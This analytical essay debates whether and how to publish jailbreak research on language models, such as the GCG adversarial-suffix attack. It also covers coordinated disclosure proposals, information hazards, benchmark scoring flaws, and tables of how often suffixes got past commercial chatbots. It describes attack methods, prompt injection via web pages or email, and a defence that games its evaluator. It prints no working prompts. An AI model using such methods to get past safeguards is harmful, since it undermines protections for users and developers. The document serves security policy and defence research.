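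These arguments make a good case that defenders need strong attacks, but a less complete case that everybody else does, since a researcher could in principle share a method only with people who build defences. Advocates of publication would answer that nobody knows in advance who those people are. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, by Zou, Wang and colleagues on the website of the security company Gray Swan, credits the 2023 paper with starting "a gold rush of research" into both jailbreaks and defences. A security company has an interest in saying so, and research on defences is useful only if some of the defences work.

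### Letting outsiders check safety claims

A company that sells access to a closed model also decides what outsiders learn about the model. It can say that it spent months on guardrails, and a customer who types in a few harmful requests will see the model refuse them. Those refusals reveal almost nothing about how the model would respond to a determined attack. A legislator deciding whether to let a hospital or a bank rely on the model is in much the same position.

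Published attack methods let people with no ties to a company test its models more rigorously. In late 2023, Meta released a model for judging whether text is safe, and Kolter said his team fooled it with GCG the same day. Meta said it hadn't designed the model to withstand such attacks. A buyer would want to know about that limitation but might not have thought to ask about it.

Publishing an attack in full also lets other researchers check the attackers' own claims. Because the GCG code was public, Tan and colleagues could run it on newer models two years later and show that a common scoring rule had inflated the attack's success rates. If Zou and colleagues had published only their success rates, readers would have had to take them on trust.

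As an alternative to full publication, a regulator could hire a trusted laboratory to run secret attacks and publish only the scores. The public would then have to trust the laboratory and whoever chose it. That's probably better than trusting the company alone, but other researchers couldn't reproduce the result or notice if the laboratory had used a weak attack.

### The premises in 2026

Zou and colleagues raised the main objection to their argument when they wrote "for the time being". They expected the risk to grow as models began to act autonomously, so their case for publishing in 2023 doesn't automatically extend to later methods.

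The 2023 premise that such methods are easy to develop looks stronger now. In *Claudini*, coding agents started from a library of 33 published attack methods, then repeatedly wrote and tested new ones without human involvement. Their best methods beat all the existing ones in the experiments. Agents built on two companies' models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6, independently arrived at the same idea, as one would expect if the premise were true.

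But the agents depended heavily on what people had already published. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the whole library, its best loss on the harmless task of forcing a model to output random tokens was 0.12. When it started with only GCG and an internet connection, its best loss was 2.12, even after it found another published method online. Most of the gains came from recombining parts of known attacks, and new ideas were rare. So the claim that "any dedicated team would find it" is partly true because earlier teams published, and it isn't an independent reason to publish the next method. The experiment didn't test agents without GCG, so it doesn't show whether somebody else would soon have found that method in 2023.

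The premise that publishing adds little harm has weakened the most. It depended on chatbots that mostly repeated what was already on the internet, but the agents in *Claudini* had unrestricted permissions on a computing cluster and could start jobs there. Kolter had described the danger in 2023. When a model reads a web page or an email on someone's behalf, an attacker can plant text in it that the model treats as an instruction, and an automated search can make that text more effective. If the model can act, a successful attack can cause actions as well as offensive text. Handwritten jailbreaks still exist, but that no longer shows that a better method adds little harm, so someone has to measure how much it adds.

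Supporters of publication can reply that higher stakes also make warnings more valuable. This argument was strong in July 2023, when many people building on these models had never heard of adversarial suffixes. It is weaker for the thirty-fourth method, because a business that ignored the first thirty-three warnings probably won't act on another. A new method can still provide a harder test for defences, so the case for publishing it in full now depends much more on whether developers run such tests and fix what they find.

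## The case for telling developers first and publishing less detail

Software security settled on coordinated disclosure as a compromise between publishing every flaw immediately and keeping flaws secret. The person who finds a flaw tells the vendor privately and stays quiet for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the vendor fixes it. The details are then published. The few days' notice that Zou and colleagues gave was very short by this standard. People who favour coordinated disclosure generally agree that research on attacks should be published eventually, but they want the companies to see it first and the public version to leave out whatever mainly helps attackers.

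### How coordinated disclosure works

Suppose a researcher finds that a malformed attachment lets a stranger take over a popular email program. She sends the vendor a private report with enough detail to reproduce the problem, and they agree on an embargo, often of about 90 days. The vendor's engineers find the faulty code and write a patch, which is released on the agreed day with a public advisory that lists the vulnerable versions and what customers should do. If the vendor has done nothing by then, the researcher usually publishes anyway. Without that deadline, vendors could go back to ignoring private reports, which drove people to full disclosure in the 1990s.

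A flaw that several vendors share is harder to handle. If one vendor patches early, attackers can compare the old program with the new one, work out what changed and attack the other vendors' customers. Somebody has to find out whose products have the flaw and get those vendors to agree on a date. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, when the US government set it up after a self-copying program called the Morris worm spread across the early internet. CERT/CC's handbook, *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), describes the process as asking "what should I do with this information?" and "who else should I tell?" until there is nothing left to do and nobody left to tell.

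In 2008, Dan Kaminsky found a way to forge answers in the domain name system, which turns web addresses into the numbers that computers use. The weakness was in the system's design, so it affected products from many vendors. Kaminsky told the vendors privately, and they released updates together on 8 July. He had hoped to withhold the details until August, but other researchers guessed them, and they were online within two weeks of the release. By then, anyone who had installed the update had some protection.

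The usual practice was slow to adapt to such cases. Security Magazine reported that FIRST, an international association of security response teams, updated its guidelines because earlier ones dealt mainly with one finder and one vendor. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* lists problems that still arise, such as vendors with incompatible disclosure policies, or a second report of a flaw that is already under embargo. A second report is a problem because if two people have found the flaw independently, a criminal may have found it too, and then the embargo mostly keeps customers from learning about it.

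Still, telling developers first has a decent record. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders improved security in several industries and made companies release patches much faster. The European Union now requires software manufacturers to have a process for such disclosures.

### A flaw that many companies share

Suffixes that transfer between models seem to call for a coordinator. *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (Spring, Galyardt and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes a mistake in one program from a flaw in a protocol, a set of rules that many programs follow to communicate. Every program that follows a flawed protocol inherits the flaw. The paper places flaws in machine-learning algorithms one level higher, because everything built with a flawed algorithm may inherit the flaw.

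A suffix that transfers between models has similar effects. A researcher with one downloaded model can find a weakness in several companies' chatbots, even if those companies share no code. If she tells only OpenAI, Google's users stay exposed. She currently has to notify each company herself, a burden that Longpre and colleagues built their reporting tool to remove. CERT/CC has already treated jailbreaks as shared flaws, in its April 2025 advisory *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks*.

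The body that maintains a protocol can fix a flaw in it, but nobody maintains safety tuning for the whole industry. The CERT Coordination Center ran into this problem when it published a note saying that classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard training method, are open to adversarial inputs. In its guide, it asks whom it should have told, since the people who described gradient descent hadn't deployed the vulnerable systems and no list existed of the products that used it. A researcher can try her suffix on each of the main commercial chatbots and write to the companies where it works, but she has no similar way to find every small firm that has built a product on a downloaded model.

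Researchers on adversarial inputs also had different disclosure habits from people in computer security. Spring and colleagues wrote in 2020 that the field worked under "a zero notification paradigm", publishing without warning anyone who used the algorithm. They thought a clash with security people was almost certain once such a flaw turned up in a widely used product. The GCG paper nearly fulfilled that prediction three years later, though the researchers did give some warning. The habit was already changing. Milad Nasr, who co-wrote the GCG paper, was also part of a team that in 2023 gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing an attack that made ChatGPT reveal training data.

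### What Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose

*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) is the fullest recent plan for applying coordinated disclosure to jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety research non-profit, and has found universal jailbreaks himself. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and governments, so he has experience of reporting flaws and a stake in how companies treat testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that most developers have no proper channel for jailbreak reports, and that the existing bounty programmes for the most dangerous jailbreaks can permanently silence participants.

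Barton-Cooper and Gleave now ask developers for four changes. The first is to limit the non-disclosure agreements that stop participants from talking. These could still cover full prompts and harmful outputs, but a researcher could describe her work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable period. She could also tell governments and any other company whose models have the same weakness. Without that exception, a researcher who reports a suffix to one company might break her contract by warning another whose models it also works on.

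They also want each developer to publish its rules for grading severity, in enough detail for a specialist to apply them. A company that grades reports about its own product has a reason to grade them low. Under their plan, an independent expert would ideally hear appeals, senior managers would have to approve any decision to overrule the expert, and the company would publish how often that happened. The other two changes are year-round reporting routes, in place of contests lasting a month or two, and regular sharing of jailbreaks and countermeasures between companies.

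Later, they would hand much of this to a clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. A researcher would submit her finding once. The clearing house would check who she was, grade the finding by a common standard and bring in outside specialists to judge whether the model's answers were dangerous. It would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. When the embargo ended, she could publish with credit and collect a bounty funded by the companies. The clearing house would also publish totals and how long each company took to fix the problems reported to it.

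The published totals might be the most useful part. People who disagree about embargoes are partly guessing whether companies use the time, and a public record would replace the guesses. But the companies paying the bounties would have some influence over the clearing house, and Longpre and colleagues warn that any central store of unfixed flaws would attract attackers. Sorting good reports from bad ones also takes a lot of resources. British security officials pointed out this burden in 2025 while broadly welcoming disclosure programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They left open how to judge severity and how to handle attacks that transfer.

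The plan also suits individual prompts better than procedures for producing them, such as GCG. A researcher who finds a prompt that works can keep it confidential and describe it in general terms. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't say whether a full description of a procedure counts as describing the work "at a high level", and most of the dispute over adversarial suffixes is about that question.

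### Earlier proposals

People expect machine-learning models to make mistakes, so telling the maker of a spam filter that it missed one email is of little use, while a simple procedure for getting any email past the filter is worth reporting. To separate the two, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, propose that each company publish its system's purpose and known limits, and that any behaviour outside that description count as a flaw. If the company rejected a report, the finder could appeal to an independent panel, which could look at confidential data that the company won't show her.

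Cattell and colleagues, in the earlier plan, measure a company against its own promises, whereas Barton-Cooper and Gleave want one standard of danger for everybody. The earlier plan works better for models made for different purposes, but it leaves a large loophole, because a company that promised nothing about jailbreaks would never have to accept a report of one. One of the plan's sample statements describes a model with no protections and puts attacks through its prompt out of scope.

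They also suggest storing the examples from each accepted report and rerunning them on later versions of the model, because a flaw that disappears in one version can return in the next. This would show whether a stored suffix works again, but it would not detect a new one.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, made a broader case for letting outsiders report flaws. It called for standard report forms and rules of conduct for researchers; company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action; and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it concerns. HackerOne, which runs bug bounties and so had a commercial interest, supported the call in *HackerOne Joins Call for Action on AI Third-Party Evaluation and Flaw Disclosure*, by Cohen and Sherrets.

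Legal protection matters because testing a chatbot for harmful answers can break the company's terms of use. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also mention this risk, but none of their four immediate measures removes it. A researcher who fears losing her account or being sued may reasonably prefer to post her finding anonymously, without an embargo that gives developers time to respond.

### A graded release

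Coordinated disclosure means telling developers about a finding before the public. Researchers still have to decide how much of it the public should eventually see, and the answer can differ for each part.

Imagine that cat poems are dangerous and that four companies train their chatbots to refuse them. A researcher invents a new search method and runs it on a downloaded model. Her suffixes then get poems out of the four chatbots on 30%, 20%, 12% and 1% of requests. She could release her work on a schedule like this, where day 1 is the day she reports it:

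| Part of the finding | Who gains from seeing it | When |
|---|---|---|
| The class of flaw (computed suffixes can get past refusals) | The companies, and businesses deciding what to let a chatbot do | Companies on day 1, everyone when the embargo ends |
| The measured rates | The companies, buyers and regulators | Companies and regulators on day 1, everyone when the embargo ends, with new rates measured after any fix |
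| The method | The companies and people who build defences | Companies on day 1, other defence researchers during the embargo, everyone once new suffixes mostly fail |
| The code | The same people, who are spared writing it | Companies on day 1, checked researchers on request, everyone last |
| The working strings | The companies, to confirm the report | Companies on day 1, the public only after the strings have stopped working everywhere |
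| The harmful outputs (the poems) | Specialists judging how dangerous the poems are | The companies and those specialists only |

A bank deciding whether to let a chatbot read customers' emails needs to know what kind of flaw was found and how often attacks succeed. The code would add almost nothing to its decision. The success rates would help attackers a little by showing which of the four chatbots to try first, which is a reason to withhold them until the companies have had time to respond. Hardly anyone outside a small group of specialists benefits from reading the poems.

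The difficult decisions are about the method and the code. Zou and colleagues called GCG straightforward to implement, and coding agents can now write and test attack methods themselves, so publishing a clear description of a method is probably equivalent in practice to publishing its code. The important decision for a new search method is therefore whether to publish more than its success rates. Even announcing only the rates reveals something. In 2023, an expert who knew only that a modest change to AutoPrompt worked on ChatGPT could have guessed much of the method.

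Withholding the method also keeps other researchers from checking the reported rates the way Tan and colleagues checked those for GCG. A clearing house could partly make up for this by repeating the researcher's tests and saying publicly whether it got similar figures.

### When there is no patch

Coordinated disclosure assumes that the vendor can do something useful during the embargo. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which leaves the flaw in place but makes it harder to exploit. The engineers with the email program could find the faulty lines and replace them. A chatbot's vulnerability to suffixes lies in what its billions of parameters have learned, not in particular lines of code. Cattell and colleagues point out that dealing with such a problem may mean retraining the model, changing its design or changing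 its intended use. Google has given a similar reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts".

So the 90 days could pass with nothing fixed. Developers would have had time to prepare a statement, but businesses that might have limited what their chatbots could do would not have known about the suffixes.

A company could also appear to have fixed the flaw when it hadn't. Suppose the company whose chatbot had the 30% rate blocks the one string in the report, so that string now works on 0% of requests. The researcher then computes new suffixes on her downloaded model, and those work on 28%. If the company had made the weakness harder to exploit, the new suffixes might work on only 4%. Outsiders often can't see which version of a model they are using or what changed, so they learn very little from retesting the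 old string. Any check at the end of the embargo has to include a search for new suffixes.

Supporters of coordinated disclosure reply that software security has never depended on perfect patches. The 2008 updates to the domain name system left its design uncorrected but made the software vary an extra number that an attacker had to guess, which multiplied the possible combinations by thousands. Spring and colleagues give a more everyday example, a file-sharing service that administrators protect by keeping it off the public internet. In both cases the flaw remained, but far fewer people could exploit it.

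Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the same can happen with jailbreaks. They dispute Google's claim, saying that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. If so, a private report gives the company those examples before attackers get them. Companies that run their own models can also update them quickly. CERT/CC makes this point about online services generally and contrasts them with household devices, which may need physical replacement.

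*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) offers some support for this reply. Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that the time needed to jailbreak some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which he attributed to engineering effort. Testers still broke every system they tried. Seven hours of skilled work would deter most casual users but not a determined group, which could share a universal string once it had one. Davies's figures cover jailbreaks in general and don't show how much of the improvement came from private reports.

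The reply works well for a single prompt, or for a family of prompts that a filter can be trained to recognize. It works for a new search method only if the company's countermeasure also stops the strings that the method would find next. But even a partial countermeasure can justify a short delay, because a few weeks' silence does the public little harm compared with giving attackers a method while every product is undefended. In July 2023 the companies could have used that time to run GCG against their own products and add filters, and the paper could still have appeared that autumn.

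A short delay does nothing about copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Moonshot can release a safer Kimi K3, but it can't make anyone delete the old one, and attackers will keep using whichever version produces the best suffixes. If the products those suffixes work on are still vulnerable when the embargo ends, the researcher can publish the class of flaw and how often the attacks succeed, so that customers can protect themselves. To keep withholding the method, she would have to argue that some methods shouldn't be public while the weakness lasts, because she could no longer say that the companies need time.

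## The case for withholding methods, or for writing fewer attack papers

Some people argue that certain methods should stay private for as long as the weakness lasts, even after the companies have had time to respond, because they worry that a paper will teach attackers too much. Others would publish fewer attacks because they think most new jailbreak papers repeat what the field already knows. The two groups agree about many papers but disagree about a few important ones.

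### Who gains from a published method

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a text-writing model called GPT-2 but held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics borrowed arguments from computer security, saying that malicious people could build such a model anyway and that defenders needed it to prepare. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, thought the critics had borrowed these arguments too quickly. Engineers can often patch a software flaw within weeks, and the patch removes the flaw completely and spreads over the internet. Where flaws are harder to fix, publishing may help attackers more than defenders. In 2003, a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system, and locksmiths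 called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that publishing a method gives attackers little if they would have learned it anyway or can't use it. It helps attackers most in a "Goldilocks zone", where they are skilled enough to apply the method but not to discover it. How much publication helps defenders, on their account, depends on whether defenders already knew about the problem, whether publication would put more people to work on it, whether an effective solution exists, and how easily that solution could spread. Shevlane and Dafoe consider only deliberate misuse, so a paper that would help attackers more than defenders might still be worth publishing for its other benefits to science.

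### Applying the questions to token-level search

Zou and colleagues justified publishing GCG by saying that any dedicated team would have found it and that similar techniques had already been published. Shevlane and Dafoe would accept the first reason if potential attackers could have formed such a team. They reject the second, along with the common argument that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. They think a researcher should instead ask what decision she would want the whole field to make.

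Suppose five groups find the same method in the same month. If each one publishes because the other four probably will, attackers get the method and every group can say that its own paper made no difference. If all five had followed a rule against publishing, the method might have stayed private. But nobody can enforce such a rule across a whole field, and a group that withholds the method alone gives up the credit and protects hardly anyone. The rule is most likely to work when few people could make the discovery, but GCG was a modest change to AutoPrompt, so many people could have found it.

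Still, Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to consider everyone who might misuse a method, not only the most capable. An intelligence service could probably have worked out GCG by itself, but an ordinary fraudster probably couldn't.

Whether the fraudster can use the published method depends partly on whether the code is released. Skilled people can write their own from a good description, so releasing code mainly helps those with less skill. That skill is becoming less necessary. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that turns published jailbreak papers into runnable attacks, and it acknowledges that this may make misuse easier.

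GCG is more useful to defenders than many other dangerous discoveries are. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge doesn't help anyone build a better bunker. But a developer who has GCG can run it on her own model before release and train the model on the strings it finds. Publication also alerted people who had never heard of the problem. The companies that run the main chatbots may have needed less help, since they employ many researchers and could have found the method themselves.

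The case for publishing GCG is weaker because no full solution existed. In 2023, companies could add filters and further training, but they didn't know how to remove the weakness. A company that runs its own chatbot could at least deliver any improvement to all its users at once.

Shevlane and Dafoe's main reason for pessimism about AI research, that misuse can exploit ordinary social habits, applies less to GCG. Criminals had used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, for example, and people can't easily stop recognizing each other by voice. Suffixes instead attack products that a few companies control. Judged by Shevlane and Dafoe's questions, GCG looks safer to publish than a voice-cloning method and riskier than an ordinary software flaw. Publishing it in 2023 was probably a close call that depended mostly on whether partial defences would work.

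They also advise researchers to judge a paper by the line of research it is likely to start. By that standard, Zou and colleagues couldn't rely much on the fact that a jailbroken chatbot did little harm in 2023, because they expected later systems to act without supervision.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" in *Information Hazards* (2011) for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. He distinguishes several forms. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. A general idea can be hazardous even without details, because a capable person can work those out. Drawing attention to a known idea can also add risk, because an attacker has many options and publicity shows which ones are promising.

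In Bostrom's terms, a working suffix is a data hazard, and the idea that a search over tokens can defeat safety tuning is an idea hazard. Newspaper coverage in July 2023 drew attention to the idea. Zou and colleagues withheld some of the data but published the idea, and Bostrom notes that merely showing something is possible can make others more likely to reproduce it.

Calling something an information hazard doesn't settle whether to publish it. Bostrom catalogues harms and explicitly does not weigh them against the benefits. He also warns that clumsy suppression often backfires. When Margaret Thatcher tried to ban *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls a rather dull book, it became a bestseller.

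Withholding data can also achieve very little once the idea is public. *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2025) reported that harmful requests written as verse often got past the refusals of 25 models. It included a harmless sample about a baker but none of the real poems. According to a WIRED report excerpted by the AI Incident Database, the researchers considered the poems too dangerous to share and said the attack was "probably easier than one might think". But anyone can learn the idea from the paper's title. Withholding the poems made the results harder for other researchers to check and probably did little to stop attackers. Schneier, in *Prompt Injection Through Poetry*, said the researchers should release their data.

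### A benchmark with secret attacks

MLCommons, an organization that publishes AI benchmarks, has a more developed policy for withholding. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 264 harmful requests, with and without known jailbreak techniques. The techniques raised the share of unsafe replies from 11.08% to 18.65%. The paper includes the scoring rules and broad results but omits the attack prompts, the code and the names of the particular attacks. Authorized auditors and trusted researchers can access the evidence.

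Maple and colleagues treat publication as irreversible, because nobody can take back a published result. They also judge each release by its worst realistic harm, whereas most people would probably think first of the typical harm.

However, MLCommons took all of these attacks from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so attackers can presumably find many of them elsewhere. Maple and colleagues also give what seems a better reason for secrecy. If the test prompts were public, developers could train their models to refuse those prompts, and scores would rise without the models becoming safer in general.

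Secrecy makes one of Maple and colleagues' results harder to interpret. Three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. Those models may have detected the attacks and refused, or they may have failed to parse the altered requests. The automated judge may also have made mistakes. An outside researcher could use the prompts to investigate, but now has to ask MLCommons for access. The only review of the attack code that Maple and colleagues mention came from an MLCommons member organization.

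Withholding also favours people who can afford to find attacks privately. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)* suggests that attackers may save private jailbreaks until more capable models arrive, much as hackers stockpile zero-day exploits. Companies also keep findings private, sometimes through the broad non-disclosure terms that Barton-Cooper and Gleave criticize. A withheld method may therefore still be available to a rich attacker and a large company, while a university group working on defences does not have it.

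Shevlane and Dafoe would answer that most potential attackers aren't rich, and that withholding still hinders them. They are probably right that most aren't rich. But if a few well-funded groups could cause most of the serious harm, withholding a method from everyone else would do much less to reduce it.

### Rando's case against most new jailbreak papers

In *Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), Javier Rando, a researcher at ETH Zurich, objects to the many jailbreak papers that report slightly higher success rates than earlier methods. He compares jailbreak research to the competition for higher accuracy on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark. He does not object to jailbreaks as such, which he regards as tests of a security feature. He praises GCG and the first methods that used one language model to attack another, because they revealed "fundamentally new approaches".

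Rando thinks researchers should avoid working on new jailbreaks unless they have a very good reason. The typical paper he objects to takes a method that already works on some model, changes it a little and reports a 5% improvement. He thinks a jailbreak paper is worth publishing at a major conference if it breaks a model or defence that somebody claims is robust, and it should use requests that the developer's own policy forbids. He also wants researchers to explore new kinds of system, such as agents that act for a user, instead of reworking known weaknesses. For example, he sees no point in finding another fictional scenario, because everyone already knows that role-play can get past refusals.

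Rando takes his model from research on buffer overflows, which can let an attacker take control of a program by sending it more data than it has reserved memory for. He says that after a well-known article explained the attack, researchers didn't write hundreds of papers that each presented another overflow. The important later work found fundamentally different ways to exploit the weakness or defended against it. The comparison makes his case look a little stronger than it is, because a programmer can repair an individual overflow once she knows about it. A company may be unable to repair a weakness to suffixes, so its customers have more reason to want regular evidence of how serious the problem is.

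Rando also points out that researchers still test robustness with the original GCG and largely ignore its slightly better successors. Those successors were useful as a collection, even if researchers learned little from most of them individually, because the agents in *Claudini* drew heavily on them to devise better attacks. But if agents can now produce such improvements themselves, a researcher has less reason to spend months on the next one.

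Rando added several replies from colleagues to his post. Some said that researchers judge their own impact badly, and each is likely to believe her paper is the exception. He agreed, and suggested consulting outside colleagues while planning a project. That might catch some weak ideas, but a rule with an exception for very good reasons won't restrain an author who decides for herself whether her reasons are good enough. Others said that even incremental work builds a community and shared knowledge. Rando largely agreed, but he would rather people built that knowledge on problems where their work is more likely to make a difference.

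He is less convincing about attacks that companies have patched. He thinks showing that a small change revives such an attack adds very little, because researchers already know that these patches leave the underlying weakness in place. But a bank deciding whether to use a particular chatbot needs to know whether the latest patch to that chatbot worked, and it can't learn that from a general expectation that patches fail.

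Repeated attacks can also show progress. In Davies's comparison of jailbreaking times, a public attack his team already knew had broken the earlier model, and the team could measure the improvement only by attacking again. Such testing doesn't always need a new method or a conference paper, since researchers can use a benchmark to rerun known attacks on each new model. A new variant is more informative when the old attack has stopped working and the company says it has solved the problem. Rando's own rule about testing claims of robustness seems to allow a paper on such a variant.

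### Misplaced goals and weak tests

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that researchers are wrong to compete for the highest attack success rate against commercial models. They fear a repeat of what happened with image classifiers, where later attacks broke more than 50 defences that leading conferences and journals had published. They expect fewer such corrections for language models because the tests cost much more to run, so a flawed result may go unchallenged for longer.

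They also think many tests mix separate questions. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, although some developers never trained their models to refuse this. A bad score may then reflect what the developer chose to allow and reveal little about the model's resistance to attack. After Zou and colleagues published their attack, some commercial products began to resist it, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust or the companies had added separate defenses around them.

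Another weakness is the common practice of having one language model judge whether another's reply is harmful. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case, in which a defence screens its replies with the same judge that is used to score it. The defence blocks everything that the judge would count as harmful, so it gets a perfect safety score even if it lets through harmful replies that the judge doesn't recognize.

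Attacks can get inflated scores as well. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) found that existing tests often made jailbreaks look more effective than they were. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), researchers gave a model the same harmful requests several times without using any jailbreak. The apparent success rate was 100% when they checked only for refusal phrases, but 50% when another model judged the content of the answers. They also found that a different evaluation procedure could move the same family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom.

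*Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compared the best single version of an attack with the combined coverage of all the versions tried. Suppose one version works on requests 1 to 5 out of ten and another on requests 4 to 8. Each has a success rate of 50%, but together they cover 80% of the requests. Across two families of attacks and three models, the measured gap was 18 to 33 percentage points. With gaps this large, a 5% improvement of the kind Rando complains about may reflect the version someone chose to test more than the method.

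Better tests would make some attack papers more useful, so these findings don't show that there are too many of them. Schwinn and colleagues propose simpler tasks for part of the research. For example, a developer could train a model to withhold a secret key unless the input contains a hidden trigger, and researchers could see whether their search finds the trigger. They would know in advance that a solution exists, as Carlini and colleagues did with their GPT-2 puzzles, and nobody would have to judge whether an answer was harmful.

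Schwinn and colleagues admit that researchers could do well on such tasks and still miss real threats. People have found that very simple rewordings get past many models, which automated searches hadn't revealed. Commercial products also surround a model with filters and monitoring, which an artificial task may leave out.

### Where the two views separate

Rando welcomes the GCG paper because it revealed a new way to attack language models. Someone who thinks dangerous methods should stay private could see that novelty as the best reason to suppress the paper, since attackers are less likely to have a new method already. She could accept that the paper taught researchers a lot and still have opposed publishing it in July 2023, if she believed it would help attackers more than defenders.

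The paper on adversarial poetry withheld its prompts, which at least partly meets the concern about misuse. By Rando's criteria, though, rewriting harmful requests as poems would probably count as another variation on a known weakness.

The two views also lead to different rules about code. Schwinn and colleagues want reviewers to discourage the use of attacks that have no open-source implementation, because other researchers can't easily reproduce the results. Someone worried about misuse would often want to keep attack code private.

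This conflict remains even when researchers use harmless test targets. The agents in *Claudini* developed some of their methods by making models output random tokens, and those methods worked against a different model trained to resist planted instructions. A researcher could follow Schwinn and colleagues' advice, never handle a harmful request, and still publish a method that helps attackers.

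## Whether inputs found on open models work on commercial products

A suffix that works only on a downloaded model is of little use to an attacker, who could edit out that model's refusals instead. Published search methods therefore matter to the public mainly if the suffixes they find also work on products such as ChatGPT and Claude. In 2023 many did, on about 2% to 87% of requests depending on the model. Later success rates vary nearly as widely, though those measured with stricter scoring are fairly low. Researchers have several explanations for why suffixes carry over from one model to another, but none fits all the results.

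### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues computed two suffixes on Vicuna and a third on Vicuna together with Guanaco, another chatbot built on Meta's LLaMA. They then tried the suffixes on 388 harmful test requests. The targets were five commercial models, all now out of date. PaLM 2 was Google's, and "Claude 1" was Claude Instant, a smaller and cheaper model than Claude 2. The table gives the percentage of requests that got a complying answer:

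| What the team sent | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request and a plain instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| The request and the better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| The request and the Vicuna-and-Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
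| Several suffixes in turn, counting any success | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

People usually quote the last row, for which the team tried up to four suffixes on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. This can raise the figure but not lower it. If four suffixes each work on 30% of requests, the combined rate is still 30% when they all work on the same requests, but about 76% (1 − 0.7^4) when their successes are independent. The count was most generous for PaLM 2, because the team also checked eight replies to each prompt and accepted any success among them, giving each request up to 32 chances.

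The rate for one suffix shows how often a string copied from a web page will work at the first attempt. The combined rate is closer to what a patient attacker could achieve, at least until the company running the model notices the repeated attempts and closes the account. But comparing the last row with the first isn't fair, because the requests in the first row had no extra prompts to try. GPT-4 also complied with 8% of the requests when nobody attacked it, so the suffixes don't account for the whole 46.9%.

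The rates in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its table. The text gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4, while the introduction gives "up to 84%" for the two together. GPT-4's rate is just under half in the table and just over half in the text.

Claude 2 complied with about eight of the 388 requests. The paper's best-known example of Claude 2 complying also depended on handwritten preparation, so it doesn't show a suffix working alone. On GPT-3.5, a team member spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that had still failed, and got nearly all of them through. So skilled human wording added a lot, even in the experiment that made automated suffixes famous.

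The suffixes also worked on nearly all requests to several open-weight models that the search hadn't used. Some of these models divide text into tokens differently from Vicuna, so a suffix's effect evidently doesn't depend entirely on the exact tokens the search chose. But the success rate was markedly lower on one of them, ChatGLM-6B, and Zou and colleagues couldn't explain why.

### Later rates, and readable prompts

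Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*, compared GCG suffixes with prompts from a method called PAIR, in which one language model writes and revises readable jailbreaks for another. They produced both on Llama-2-7B-Chat and tried them on GPT-4 and on o1-preview, a later OpenAI model. They used two sets of harmful requests, the 520 in AdvBench and the 100 in a set called MaliciousInstruct. The success rates in percent were:

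| Attack | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, MaliciousInstruct | o1-preview, AdvBench | o1-preview, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG suffixes | 27.2 | 87.0 | 43.3 | 72.0 |
| Readable PAIR prompts | 85.6 | 91.0 | 72.1 | 54.0 |

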